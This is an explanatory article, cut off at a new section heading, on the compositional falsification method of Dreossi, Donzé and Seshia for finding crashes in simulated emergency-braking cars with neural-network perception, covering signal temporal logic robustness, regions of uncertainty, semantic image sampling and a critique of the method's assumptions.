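# Compositional falsification of neural-network-based cyber-physical systems: the VeHICaL work of Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia

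## Finding failures in vehicles that see through a neural network

A cyber-physical system uses software to control a physical process, as in a car with automatic braking. Many of these systems now interpret camera images with a deep neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on labelled examples. Such networks make mistakes, and a small deliberate alteration to an image can change a confident answer. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) asked whether a wrong output from the network can make the whole system fail, and presented a method that searches for such failures in simulation.

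The work is part of VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a project that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded in 2016 with a "Frontier" award of $4.6 million over five years, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, led the project, with colleagues there, at Caltech and at the University of North Carolina. It mainly studied machines that share control with people, such as semi-autonomous cars and drones with human operators. According to the award page at CPS-VO (2018), an online archive of research on cyber-physical systems, the aim was to design controllers and human interfaces together, with provable guarantees. Neural-network perception was one topic among several. Seshia, Bajcsy and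 colleagues (2017) listed "Verification of Learning-based CPS" among the first-year results in *VeHICaL*, their slides for that year's project meeting. The longer journal version of the paper (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2019), which has the same title, credits the VeHICaL grant, CNS-1545126. The acknowledgement in the conference paper by Dreossi and colleagues lists other grants but not that one, although CPS-VO files the conference paper under the VeHICaL number.

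### The braking example

Dreossi and colleagues use an automatic emergency braking system to explain the problem. A camera on the car photographs the road ahead, and an image classifier, which is a neural network, labels each photograph "car" or "no car". A controller uses the label, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the brake and the accelerator. The car slows down or keeps going, and the next photograph shows the obstacle at a new distance. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions change what the camera records next.

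Because of the loop, a network's test score is a poor guide to the safety of the car, and two networks with equal scores can produce very different numbers of crashes. The usual score is an error rate, the number of false alarms and misses divided by the number of test pictures. It treats the pictures as independent and counts every miss the same, but on the road a miss affects the pictures that follow. If the network misses a stationary car in one frame at long range, it may detect the car in the next frame with plenty of road left. If it misses the same car for a full second at 20 metres per second, the vehicle loses 20 metres of braking distance.

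### Three obstacles

Dreossi and colleagues name three difficulties in checking whether this car always keeps more than 5 metres from the obstacle in front.

One difficulty is the size of the input space. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. That makes 256^(1000×600×3) possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. A single drive involves a sequence of pictures, as well as the pedal and steering signals. Most of the possible pictures are visual noise that no road camera will ever record, but no simple formula picks out the realistic ones.

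The simulation models are also hard to verify formally, because engineers write them in C, C++ or Simulink (a graphical modelling environment), which often lack the clear mathematical semantics a proof tool needs. The models also contain third-party components whose internals are opaque or poorly specified. An analyst may only be able to run the model and observe its output.

The deepest difficulty is that correct perception has no formal definition. It is easy to define the correct output of a program that sorts a list, but nobody can define mathematically which arrays of 1.8 million numbers show a car. By 2017 researchers had proposed substitutes, including the probability that a network misclassifies an input and the smallest change to a picture that flips its label. Both are properties of the network alone and don't show whether the vehicle stops in time.

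Dreossi and colleagues avoid needing the missing definition by specifying the behaviour of the vehicle. "The distance stays above 5 metres" is a precise requirement that does not mention pictures. A misclassification then matters only if it brings the car too close to something. However, a car with a poor network can still meet the requirement if the network's mistakes happen to be harmless in the situations tested.

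Other researchers have since tried to state a requirement for perception itself. A perception contract assumes a bound on the error of a camera-based estimate, such as distance, that is tight enough to prove that the closed loop stays safe. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), recent stochastic and neural-network versions of these contracts are still not a complete or straightforward solution.

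### Why search for failures instead of proving safety

Falsification means searching for an input that makes a system violate its specification. In the 2017 formulation, the system model is a simulator with a set of states, a set of inputs and a function that computes the next state from the current state, the current input and the time. A run produces a trace, the list of states over time. The task is to find a starting state and a sequence of inputs whose trace violates the specification. A successful search gives the engineer a counterexample to replay and debug, but a failed search does not prove that the system meets its specification, because it may have missed a violation.

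A proof of safety would be much more useful because it would cover every input, but proof tools need a mathematical description of the system, which opaque simulators do not provide. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) also note in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the verification problem is undecidable in many practical cases, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance of it.

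Proof has nevertheless become possible for small camera-based systems. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed an emergency braking benchmark in which a generative network replaces the camera and produces a 32-by-32-pixel picture for each state of the car. They divided the possible starting speeds and distances into 10,000 cells. For the grayscale version, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours of computation on graphics processors. On a colour version, they have resolved a little over 80% of the cells. These guarantees hold for the generative network's pictures, and no formal result connects those pictures to the camera's output. The new procedure still begins with falsification, the step that needs the least computation, and plain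 random sampling finds most of the failing runs.

### Writing the requirement down

An automatic search needs the requirement in a form that software can evaluate. Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality such as *dist* − 5 > 0. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not" and "and", and with operators that refer to time:

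- "Always φ" over a time window requires φ to hold at every moment of the window.
- "Eventually φ" requires φ to hold at one moment of the window at least.
- "φ₁ until φ₂" requires φ₂ to hold at some moment of the window, and φ₁ to hold from the start up to that moment.

"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it, but a yes or no throws away information. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that it cannot distinguish a value just over a limit from one far beyond it. They therefore compute a number called robustness, which is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. (The word has nothing to do here with a network's resistance to manipulated images.)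 The rules are short:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| predicate p > 0 | the value of p |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| always φ | the minimum robustness of φ over the window |
| eventually φ | the maximum robustness of φ over the window |

If the requirement is that the distance to the obstacle is always at least 5 metres, a run with successive distances of 12, 7 and 3 metres has margins of 12 − 5 = 7, 7 − 5 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2. "Always" takes the minimum margin, so the robustness is −2, meaning that the car violated the requirement by 2 metres at the worst moment. If the requirement were "eventually at least 5 metres", the robustness of the same run would be the maximum margin, 7.

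"Until" combines both operations. For each moment t′ in the window, take the robustness of φ₂ at t′ and the lowest robustness of φ₁ up to t′, and keep the smaller of the two. The best result over all t′ is the robustness of the formula:

ρ(φ₁ until φ₂, t) = max over t′ of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), min over t″ from t to t′ of ρ(φ₁, t″) )

The preprint of the 2017 paper has slips in this part. It writes predicates with "<" but assigns them the robustness p, which would give a satisfied predicate a negative score. Its abbreviations for "or" and "eventually" are also missing symbols. Donzé and Maler's rules are consistent. They use p ≥ 0 where the table has p > 0, which matters only when p is zero.

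A run's robustness score r is an exact safety margin, because any other run whose margins differ from the first run's by less than the size of r at every moment gets the same verdict. A run that keeps its distance with 2 metres to spare would still pass if every distance were off by 1.9 metres. However, the score does not account for timing. Donzé and Maler give an example in which one signal meets an "eventually" requirement for most of the window and another barely meets it before the deadline, yet both get the same score because their peaks are equally high. Units can also distort the score of a combined formula, since the minimum of a margin in metres and a margin in engine revolutions depends on the units chosen.

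### From a score to a search

Scoring every run turns falsification into a minimisation problem. The goal is to find the input with the lowest robustness, and the search stops as soon as a score drops below zero. Suppose one simulated drive has distances of 12, 11 and 10 metres and another has 12, 7 and 5.5. Both satisfy the 5-metre rule, but their scores are 5 and 0.5, so it makes sense to try more inputs near those of the second drive.

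Dreossi and colleagues run this search with Breach, a toolbox that Donzé had developed for the Matlab programming environment. In *BreachFlows*, Donzé (2020) describes a cycle of generating input signals, monitoring the output against the requirements and using an optimiser to choose the next input. He reports that academics, car makers and other companies use the toolbox. The optimiser treats the simulator as a black box. It has to work without derivatives because the nested minima and maxima put kinks in the robustness function. The function can also have many separate valleys, so a search may settle in one where the score is still positive and miss a violation in another.

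Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a benchmark that shows the size of an ordinary falsification problem. The model is a car with an automatic transmission, and the requirement is that its speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds. Throttle and brake can vary continuously, so the search sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three, and interpolates between them. Each input is therefore a list of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness of about 0.4, which is a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and about −0.2, which is a counterexample.

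Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser in this cycle with a large language model that receives the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs. It was compared with the tools in a 2025 competition on 21 requirements from benchmarks without cameras, and came first or joint first on 14. On six requirements, its first guess was a counterexample every time, presumably because signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" already suggest what to try. On four others, it found no counterexample within its limit of 100 simulations.

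### Mapping the safe inputs

A counterexample is a single run that violates the specification. Dreossi and colleagues also need to know more broadly which inputs are safe. They call the set of inputs for which a model satisfies the specification its validity domain. Sampling approximates this set. For a braking model with two inputs, the initial speed and the initial distance, Breach can simulate many combinations and check whether each run satisfies the formula. If an engineer plots the safe combinations in green and the unsafe ones in red, the edge of the validity domain lies somewhere between the two colours. Fifty speeds and fifty distances take 2,500 simulations. A finer grid locates the edge more precisely, but it can still miss a thin unsafe strip between neighbouring samples.

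This works well for two numbers but is hopeless for the 1.8 million numbers in a picture. Minimising robustness does not help either. When a classifier answers only "car" or "no car", most small changes to a picture don't change its answer, so the drive and its robustness score stay the same and the optimiser can't tell which way to search. Dreossi and colleagues therefore split the task into a search over driving conditions and a search over images.

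## Simulated emergency braking and the conditions in which a camera error matters

The search over driving conditions looks for speeds and distances at which a wrong label could cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues first demonstrated it on a car simulated in Simulink, with a four-speed automatic transmission and an emergency braking system. In each run, the car approaches a stationary vehicle, starting at a speed between 0 and 40 miles per hour and a distance between 0 and 60 metres. The third input is the camera picture.

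The car has two ways to notice the obstacle. Its radar measures the distance exactly, but only up to 30 metres. Beyond that the car depends on the camera and the image classifier. The controller combines the car's speed, the obstacle's speed, the distance and the classifier's label to calculate the time to collision and other safety indices, and these determine one of four modes:

- Safe: nobody has to brake yet.
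- Warning: a collision threatens unless the driver brakes.
- Braking: the driver has not reacted, so the automatic brake slows the car.
- Collision mitigation: it is too late to avoid a crash, and full braking limits the damage.

If the classifier detects the obstacle beyond 30 metres, the controller enters warning mode early; otherwise, it gets no alert until the radar detects the obstacle. The camera therefore gives the controller only a little extra time. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels 17.9 metres per second and covers the stretch from 60 to 30 metres in 1.7 seconds.

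The specification is that the distance always stays above zero, so that the car never hits the obstacle. This is weaker than the 5-metre rule in the introductory example. The robustness of a run is the smallest distance during it.

### Two cars that need no pictures

To find out where the label matters, Dreossi and colleagues replace the neural network with two imaginary classifiers. Every label is right in the perfect-classifier model, M⁺, and wrong in the always-wrong model, M⁻.

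Neither model needs an image, because the simulator tracks the obstacle's position and can supply either the correct label or its opposite. The only remaining inputs are speed and distance, so an engineer can plot every combination in two dimensions.

An obstacle is always present in this demonstration, so the always-wrong classifier outputs "no car" every time, and the model behaves like a car that has radar but no camera. The demonstration also can't test false alarms, which could make a car brake in front of the traffic behind it when the road ahead is empty.

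### The algorithm on this car

The method, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1, takes the simulated car and the specification and goes through these steps:

1. Build the perfect-classifier model and the always-wrong model.
2. With Breach, sample the validity domain of each, here the combinations of speed and distance from which that car avoids the obstacle.
3. Subtract the second domain from the first. The result is the region of uncertainty, which contains the inputs that are safe in the perfect-classifier model and unsafe in the always-wrong model.
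4. Pass the region to the machine-learning analyzer, which searches for pictures that the real network misclassifies. It only has to consider pictures that fit the region, with a vehicle at the right distance.
5. Run the complete car, with its real network, on the speeds, distances and pictures that the analyzer returns. A run that violates the specification is a system-level counterexample.
6. If no run fails, update the region and go back to step 4. The loop stops when it finds a counterexample or runs out of computing resources.

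In symbols, if U⁺ and U⁻ are the two validity domains, the region of uncertainty is U⁺ \ U⁻, the part of U⁺ that lies outside U⁻. Each input falls into one of four groups:

| With a perfect classifier | With an always-wrong classifier | What the algorithm does with the input |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | discards it |
| safe | unsafe | adds it to the region of uncertainty |
| unsafe | unsafe | returns it as a failure |
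| unsafe | safe | returns it as a failure |

The first group contains slow cars that start far away and have room to stop even if only the radar detects the obstacle. The third contains fast cars that start so close that they cannot stop in time, whatever label the network gives. *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS* (Seshia, 2017), a set of slides for a project meeting, describes the region between them as the one where the network's output "matters".

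No run that starts within 30 metres can be in the region, which rules out half of the map. The controller does not use the classifier at that range, so both models behave identically and the subtraction leaves none of these runs.

One point inside the region is a speed of 25 miles per hour and a distance of 40 metres. At that speed the car covers the 10 metres to radar range in 0.9 seconds. The camera's labels during that time determine whether the car crashes, even though the radar still leaves 30 metres in which to stop. Stopping from a speed v within a distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, which here is 11.2²/60, or about 2.1 metres per second squared. Ordinary car brakes can achieve several times that. The car whose camera is always wrong still crashes, presumably because the simulated controller brakes late or gently. The region therefore depends on the controller and the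 brakes as well as the camera, and an engineer could shrink it without retraining the network by making the car brake harder after radar contact.

The split also separates the computationally demanding parts of the search. Breach can map the speeds and distances without running the network, and the analyzer can test the network on thousands of pictures without simulating a drive. Seshia notes that engineers can design and run the two tools independently. They then need to run the complete car only on the few candidates that come out of both. Engineers can also leave out the two extreme models and test the complete car directly on the analyzer's pictures, as Dreossi and colleagues do in the second demonstration of the journal version.

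In the step 6 update, one harmless run is not a reason to remove the whole speed-distance combination from the region, because the run tests only one picture. Another picture at the same speed and distance, with the obstacle further to one side or in dimmer light, may still cause a crash.

### Is constant error the worst case?

The subtraction discards an input that is safe both when the network is always right and when it is always wrong. This is justified only if no mixture of right and wrong labels is worse than constant error. The real network gets some frames right and others wrong, and the order can matter.

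Let U be the set of inputs that are safe with the real network. The algorithm needs U to lie between the two extremes:

U⁻ ⊆ U ⊆ U⁺

The left half means that if a car is safe when the classifier always errs, it is also safe when the classifier errs only sometimes. The right half means that classifier errors never prevent a crash that would happen with a perfect classifier.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe the region as "all environment behaviors that could lead to a system-level failure" when the network malfunctions. That is correct only if the left half holds, which they do not prove. They say only that U⁺ is "expected" to contain U⁻. Even if it does, this compares only the two extremes and does not cover the cases between them.

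The assumption is plausible for the Simulink car. The controller can only brake or not brake, so a correct label tends to start the braking earlier, and the car is then slower when it gets close. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold, though, because a brief detection followed by a miss slows the car a little, which lengthens the time to collision and can delay the next braking mode. Whether the delay ever outweighs the benefit of the lower speed depends on the controller's thresholds.

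The assumption can fail completely when a car can steer. The following illustration does not come from the papers. A car drives at 20 metres per second in the right-hand lane of two lanes going the same way. A post half a metre wide stands 60 metres ahead, on the line between the lanes. Each lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, so a car in the middle of either lane clears the post by 0.6 metres.

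While the classifier reports an obstacle, the controller moves the car left at 1.75 metres per second until it reaches the middle of the left lane. Otherwise, the controller moves the car right at the same rate until it reaches the middle of the right lane. A full lane change takes two seconds, and the car reaches the post after three.

| Labels during the three seconds | Position at the post | Result |
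|---|---|---|
| "obstacle" throughout (perfect classifier) | middle of the left lane | passes with 0.6 m to spare |
| "no obstacle" throughout (always wrong) | middle of the right lane | passes with 0.6 m to spare |
| "obstacle" for two seconds, then "no obstacle" for one | on the line between the lanes | hits the post |

In the third run, the car completes its lane change, loses sight of the post, starts to move back and crashes. The network is right for two of the three seconds, yet the car would not have crashed if the network had never detected the post. The algorithm would discard this starting point at step 3, because both extreme cars get past the post.

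A similar effect occurs in switched systems, in which a rule selects one of several linear laws of motion at each moment. Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, notes that some two-dimensional systems settle down under any constant choice of law but become unstable when the choice alternates in certain periodic patterns.

Testing a few flicker patterns as well as the two extremes would not solve the problem in general either. Morris constructs a four-dimensional system with four laws that settles under every periodic pattern but fails to settle under a pattern that never exactly repeats. The system combines two copies of a smaller one. Among periodic patterns, only those with one particular period can keep a copy moving. The ratio of the two copies' speeds is irrational, so no periodic pattern can fit both. These results concern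 the long-run behaviour of linear systems, whereas a crash takes seconds, so they support the objection only by analogy.

Changing labels also played a part in a real crash. In March 2018 an automated Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that when the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system assumed she was travelling in the next lane, in the same direction as the car. The article *Blind Spot* adds that the system reset its tracking with each new label, so it did not recognise that she was moving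 into the car's path.

None of this proves that a constant wrong label would have saved her, but the crash does show how a controller that uses the history of its labels can be sensitive to changes in them. The crash also involved more than two labels, while Dreossi and colleagues restrict their account to two-label classifiers "without loss of generality". A two-label classifier can mislabel a frame in only one way, but a four-label classifier can do so in three, so more than one model can be "always wrong".

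### How much the assumption costs

The obvious reply is that Dreossi and colleagues do not promise a proof. They run each candidate from the region on the complete car before counting it as a counterexample, so a false assumption cannot turn a harmless candidate into a reported crash. A false assumption can still hide real crashes among the discarded inputs, but falsification never rules out missed crashes.

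The reply works for the region but not for the inputs that fail with a perfect classifier. The algorithm returns those as failures too, which relies on the right half of the assumption. Suppose that, in the constructed example, a wall blocks the left lane and the controller does not check for it. With a perfect classifier the car steers into the wall, but with a network that misses the post it stays safely in its lane. The input counts as a failure even if the real car would not crash. An engineer would still want to know about it because it exposes a controller fault unrelated to perception, but someone must run the real network on it to find out whether it is a counterexample for the car as built.

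Both gaps are easy to narrow. An engineer can run the complete car on the inputs that fail with a perfect classifier, and on a sample of the discarded ones. Breach could also treat the label as another input signal and search over the times when it changes. In the post example, a single label change is enough to cause the crash, so the search would have only one extra number to vary, the time of that change.

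### From falsification to proof

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) call the falsification framework very useful for debugging but find it unclear how it could provide guarantees. Dreossi and colleagues write in the journal version that the scheme would become a proof method with a verifier that can prove the two extreme models safe and a systematic refinement that covers the whole region of uncertainty.

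The verifier would replace the sampling in step 2. It would have to prove that every speed and distance in a region of the map is safe, including those between the samples. This would require a mathematical description that many Simulink models lack.

The refinement would replace the search in steps 4 to 6. It could, for example, divide the region into small cells and try to prove for each cell that the network makes no dangerous mistake on any picture the car could encounter there. If a proof failed, it would divide that cell further. In the 2018 version of the scheme by Dreossi and colleagues, one can conclude that the specification holds if the analyzer finds no errors and the system-level verifier can prove that there are no counterexamples. An analyzer that only samples pictures cannot support this conclusion.

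A proof would also need the assumption about constant error, which the two conditions do not include. An engineer could prove this assumption for a particular controller, perhaps by showing that an extra detection never leaves the car faster or closer to the obstacle. Otherwise, the engineer would have to replace the always-wrong model with one in which the label can be right or wrong at every moment, and the verifier would have to cover every possible sequence of right and wrong labels.

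Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the proof differently in their 2018 paper, using contracts. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract, for the brakes and the vehicle, requires the car to stop within three seconds if the label is "red". The other, for the network, requires any picture close enough to a known example to get the same label as that example. If both contracts hold and together imply the requirement, the car is safe for those pictures. The second contract is the difficult one to prove. They report proofs for 177 regions of the input space of a collision-avoidance system for drones, but its networks take five numbers as input and have 300 hidden units, making them much smaller than a network that reads camera images.

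Sequences of labels are the subject of later work by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They also begin with perfect perception, to find faults in the controller and the vehicle. They then leave the network out and compute which sequences of outputs would keep the system safe:

1. They describe the controller and the vehicle as a machine with finitely many states, and add an error state that stands for a violation of the requirement.
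2. They work backwards from the error state to find the states in which the network can no longer prevent the violation.
3. They remove those states and the outputs that lead to them. What remains is a smaller machine that accepts only safe sequences of outputs.

They call the result the weakest assumption because it rules out only what safety requires. The whole system is safe exactly when the network and its sensors satisfy it. For the car and the post, it would accept both constant sequences and reject the one in which the label changes after two seconds. Computing it requires a finite-state description of the controller and the vehicle, which an opaque simulator does not provide.

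Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they propose monitoring it while the system runs. The monitor usually has no access to the vehicle's true state, because the network is there to estimate it. It then has to check the network's outputs alone, and must reject some sequences that would have been safe.

Researchers have also replaced the two extremes with probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a model that assigns, for each true state of the system, a probability to every output the network might give. Unlike either extreme, this model can represent a network that is usually right, and the analysis produces a probability of failure rather than a yes-or-no result. But the probabilities depend on the conditions. The network in that work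 guides a taxiing aircraft and performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so an average over both would misstate the risk in each.

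## Finding the images that cause a crash

Once Breach has mapped the speeds and distances at which a wrong label could cause a crash, the machine-learning analyzer looks for pictures that the real network gets wrong at those distances. By 2017 researchers already had several ways to fool an image classifier, and many of them worked by changing individual pixels. The fast gradient sign method, for example, calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel value, then shifts every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

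x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x))

Here x is the original picture, x* is the altered one and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to minimise. The two pictures can look the same to a person.

In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues argue that an analysis of a vehicle should prioritize changes that occur naturally in its surroundings, such as dimmer light or a change in the position of the car ahead. Pixel attacks usually ignore this context, and they aim for any wrong label, even one that does not affect the vehicle. Dreossi and colleagues still consider such attacks worth studying for security. A search over positions and brightness would not find a sticker that hides a car from the network.

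### Three numbers in place of pixels

For the braking demonstration, Dreossi and colleagues describe a road picture with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- sideways position, from left to right
- distance, from near to far
- brightness, from dark to bright

These numbers form a space, called an abstract space in the 2017 work and a semantic feature space in later work. A picture generator turns each point into a picture of a car on a desert road. The point (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture with a car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture with a car far away on the right.

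The generator also removes the need to define what a car looks like. It puts a car in every picture, so the correct label is always "car" and any other answer is a mistake. However, the analyzer can find only mistakes on pictures that the generator can make by varying the three numbers. The background is always the same desert road, so the search cannot find a weakness that appears only in rain or on a city street.

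### A map of the network's mistakes

Even with three numbers, the analyzer cannot test every point. It therefore builds a simple approximation of the network, which predicts the label at points between the tested ones. The paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 2:

1. Choose a batch of points, generate their pictures and record the network's labels. Add the results to those from earlier rounds.
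2. Interpolate between the recorded labels to get a function that predicts a label for every point in the space.
3. Choose fresh test points and compare the function's predictions with the network's labels.
4. If the share of disagreements is no higher than a chosen limit ε, return the function. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Here ε is an error limit, unrelated to the pixel shift above. The pseudocode in the preprint of the conference paper takes the test labels from the approximation itself, which would always make the error zero. The definition in the text correctly takes them from the network.

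For a given distance, an engineer can use the function to find the sideways positions and brightness levels at which the network probably misses the car. The function can be wrong, particularly near the edge of a group of the network's mistakes or around an isolated one, so the engineer still has to run each candidate picture through the real network.

### Spreading the samples evenly

The quality of the map depends on where the samples fall. Random points leave gaps and clumps. A regular grid avoids clumps but repeats the same few values, so a grid of 1,000 points in three dimensions tests only ten positions, ten distances and ten brightness levels. Dreossi and colleagues instead use low-discrepancy sequences. Discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the space, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. A low value means no region gets far too many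 or far too few samples.

One such sequence is the Halton sequence. To find a coordinate of point number *i*, write *i* in some base and mirror its digits behind the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. In base 3, it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. Each coordinate uses a different prime base. The first six points in bases 2 and 3 are:

| Point | Base 2 | Base 3 |
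|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 |

If you cut the unit square into halves in one direction and thirds in the other, each of the six cells contains exactly one of these points. Six random points would be spread this evenly about 1.5% of the time. A third coordinate, such as brightness, would use base 5 and start 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5, 1/25. The sequence also suits Algorithm 2 because each new round can continue where the last one ended, filling the gaps between earlier points.

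The other method is lattice sampling, which places the points on a slanted grid. In a common version with N points, the first coordinate of point *i* is *i*/N. Each other coordinate is the fractional part of *i*α, where α is a fixed irrational number. If α is √2, for example, the coordinate for point 3 is 0.243, because 3√2 ≈ 4.243.

### What the maps showed

Dreossi and colleagues tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two well-known networks of the time that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network labelled 1,000 pictures from a lattice sample, and the team used linear interpolation to turn each network's labels into a map. The map for AlexNet disagreed with the network on 26 of 300 random test points (8.67%), and the map for Inception-v3 disagreed on 52 (17.33%).

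These rates measure the accuracy of the maps, not of the networks. Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars than AlexNet, even though its map was less accurate. With a limit of ε = 0.1, Algorithm 2 would have accepted the AlexNet map and taken more samples for Inception-v3.

AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included too few pictures of cars in that position. Inception-v3 mislabelled the picture at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589) but labelled the pictures around it correctly. Both networks are old, and the results come from one artificial scene, so they are weak evidence about perception in current cars. They do show that the analyzer can find both a broad weakness and a single error.

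### From a picture to a crash

To find a mistake that causes a crash, Dreossi and colleagues start with a speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 metres, a point in the region of uncertainty. They set the picture's distance parameter to 0.2. On the AlexNet map for brightness 0.2, they find mistakes at sideways positions from 0.4 to 0.5. The resulting picture, (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), shows a car in the middle of a rather dark road. When they run the complete simulated car with this picture, the robustness is −24.60, so the car crashes.

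They report these runs:

| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Picture: sideways, distance, brightness | Robustness | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | −24.60 | yes |
| 27 | 45 | 0.5, 0.225, 0.2 | −23.86 | yes |
| 27 | 45 | 1.0, 0.225, 0.2 | 9.09 | no |
| 31 | 56 | 0.5, 0.28, 0.2 | −24.38 | yes |
| 31 | 56 | 0.0, 0.28, 0.2 | 12.41 | no |
| 28 | 50 | not reported | 9.93 | no |
| 24 | 35 | not reported | 7.40 | no |
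| 25 | 45 | not reported | 7.67 | no |

The pairs at 27 and 31 mph provide the most convincing evidence. Within each pair, speed, distance and brightness stay the same, and only the obstacle's sideways position changes. At 31 mph, moving the obstacle from the middle of the road to the left raises the robustness from −24.38 to 12.41. AlexNet now detects the obstacle, and the car stops in time.

The journal version marks the last three rows as "benign" misclassifications. But if these points lie in the region of uncertainty, a car whose labels were all wrong would crash there, so either the network labelled some later frames correctly or the sampled edge of the region is inaccurate.

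The conversion from metres to distance in the picture is also set by hand. The reported pairs imply that the distance parameter is the distance in metres divided by 200, since 40 metres becomes 0.2 and 56 metres becomes 0.28. The experiment does not check whether a car drawn at 0.2 is the size a real camera would record at 40 metres. If the scale is wrong, the network may be failing on pictures that correspond to a different distance.

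Much of the sampling was wasted, because the braking test uses the camera only between 30 and 60 metres, which is 0.15 to 0.3 on the same distance scale. An even sample of 1,000 points puts only about 150 of them in that range. Sampling only that range would have given a much finer map with the same number of points. The region of uncertainty is meant to narrow the sampling in this way.

Dreossi and colleagues do not compare their method with whole-system search, which runs the complete car as one black box. AlexNet missed cars across a whole band of positions, so a simpler search might have found these crashes too. The experiment shows that the compositional search works but not that it is faster, and researchers measured the difference only in later work.

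### A mistake that makes no difference

The isolated Inception-v3 mistake has a distance parameter of 0.0244, which corresponds to 4.88 metres. The simulated car relies on radar at that range and ignores the camera. When Dreossi and colleagues tested this case, the car crashed from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, exactly as it did with a perfect classifier.

In their 2018 paper, however, Dreossi and colleagues show a picture that Inception-v3 misclassifies, with a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, and say that it could lead to a safety violation. It is probably the same picture, although they give no coordinates. The 2018 requirement is stricter because the gap must be at least 2 metres. But if the controller ignores the label within 30 metres, a wrong label at 4.88 metres cannot cause a violation of either requirement. The 2018 description would fit a car without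 radar.

### Why the simulated car does not stop

The crash at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) is surprising because moderate braking after radar contact would be enough to prevent it. The following calculations are not from the papers. At radar contact, 30 metres remain, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in 11.2²/(2 × 7), or about 9 metres. Even if the car starts braking one second after radar contact, it needs only about 20 metres.

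The simulated car needed far more. Its distance to the obstacle can become negative, so the simulation evidently lets it drive through the obstacle. A robustness of −24.60 means the car got 24.6 metres past the obstacle and had travelled 54.6 metres since radar contact. If it held its speed until radar contact, its average deceleration after that was at most 1.1 metres per second squared. In all three crashes, the car travelled as far as it would have in 5.7 to 5.8 seconds at its starting speed, which suggests that the simulation stopped after a fixed time and that the car had hardly braked.

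The runs that start at 4.88 metres support the same conclusion. A car travelling at 4 mph needs to decelerate at only 0.33 metres per second squared to stop within that distance, yet the simulated car crashes even with a perfect classifier.

Dreossi and colleagues give no deceleration value that would identify the cause. They cite a braking algorithm for commercial vehicles as the basis of the system, and that algorithm, like the simulated controller, gives the driver time to react before it brakes. This delay may explain part of the result, but the cause lies in the simulated controller or vehicle, not the camera.

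The crashes therefore don't predict what real cars do. According to *Emergency Braking*, a page of a Kia owner's manual, strong automatic braking for a stopped vehicle works from 6 to 47 mph, which includes the example's 25 mph. Only the procedure for tracing a crash back to a particular kind of picture carries over from the experiment.

### The cow detector

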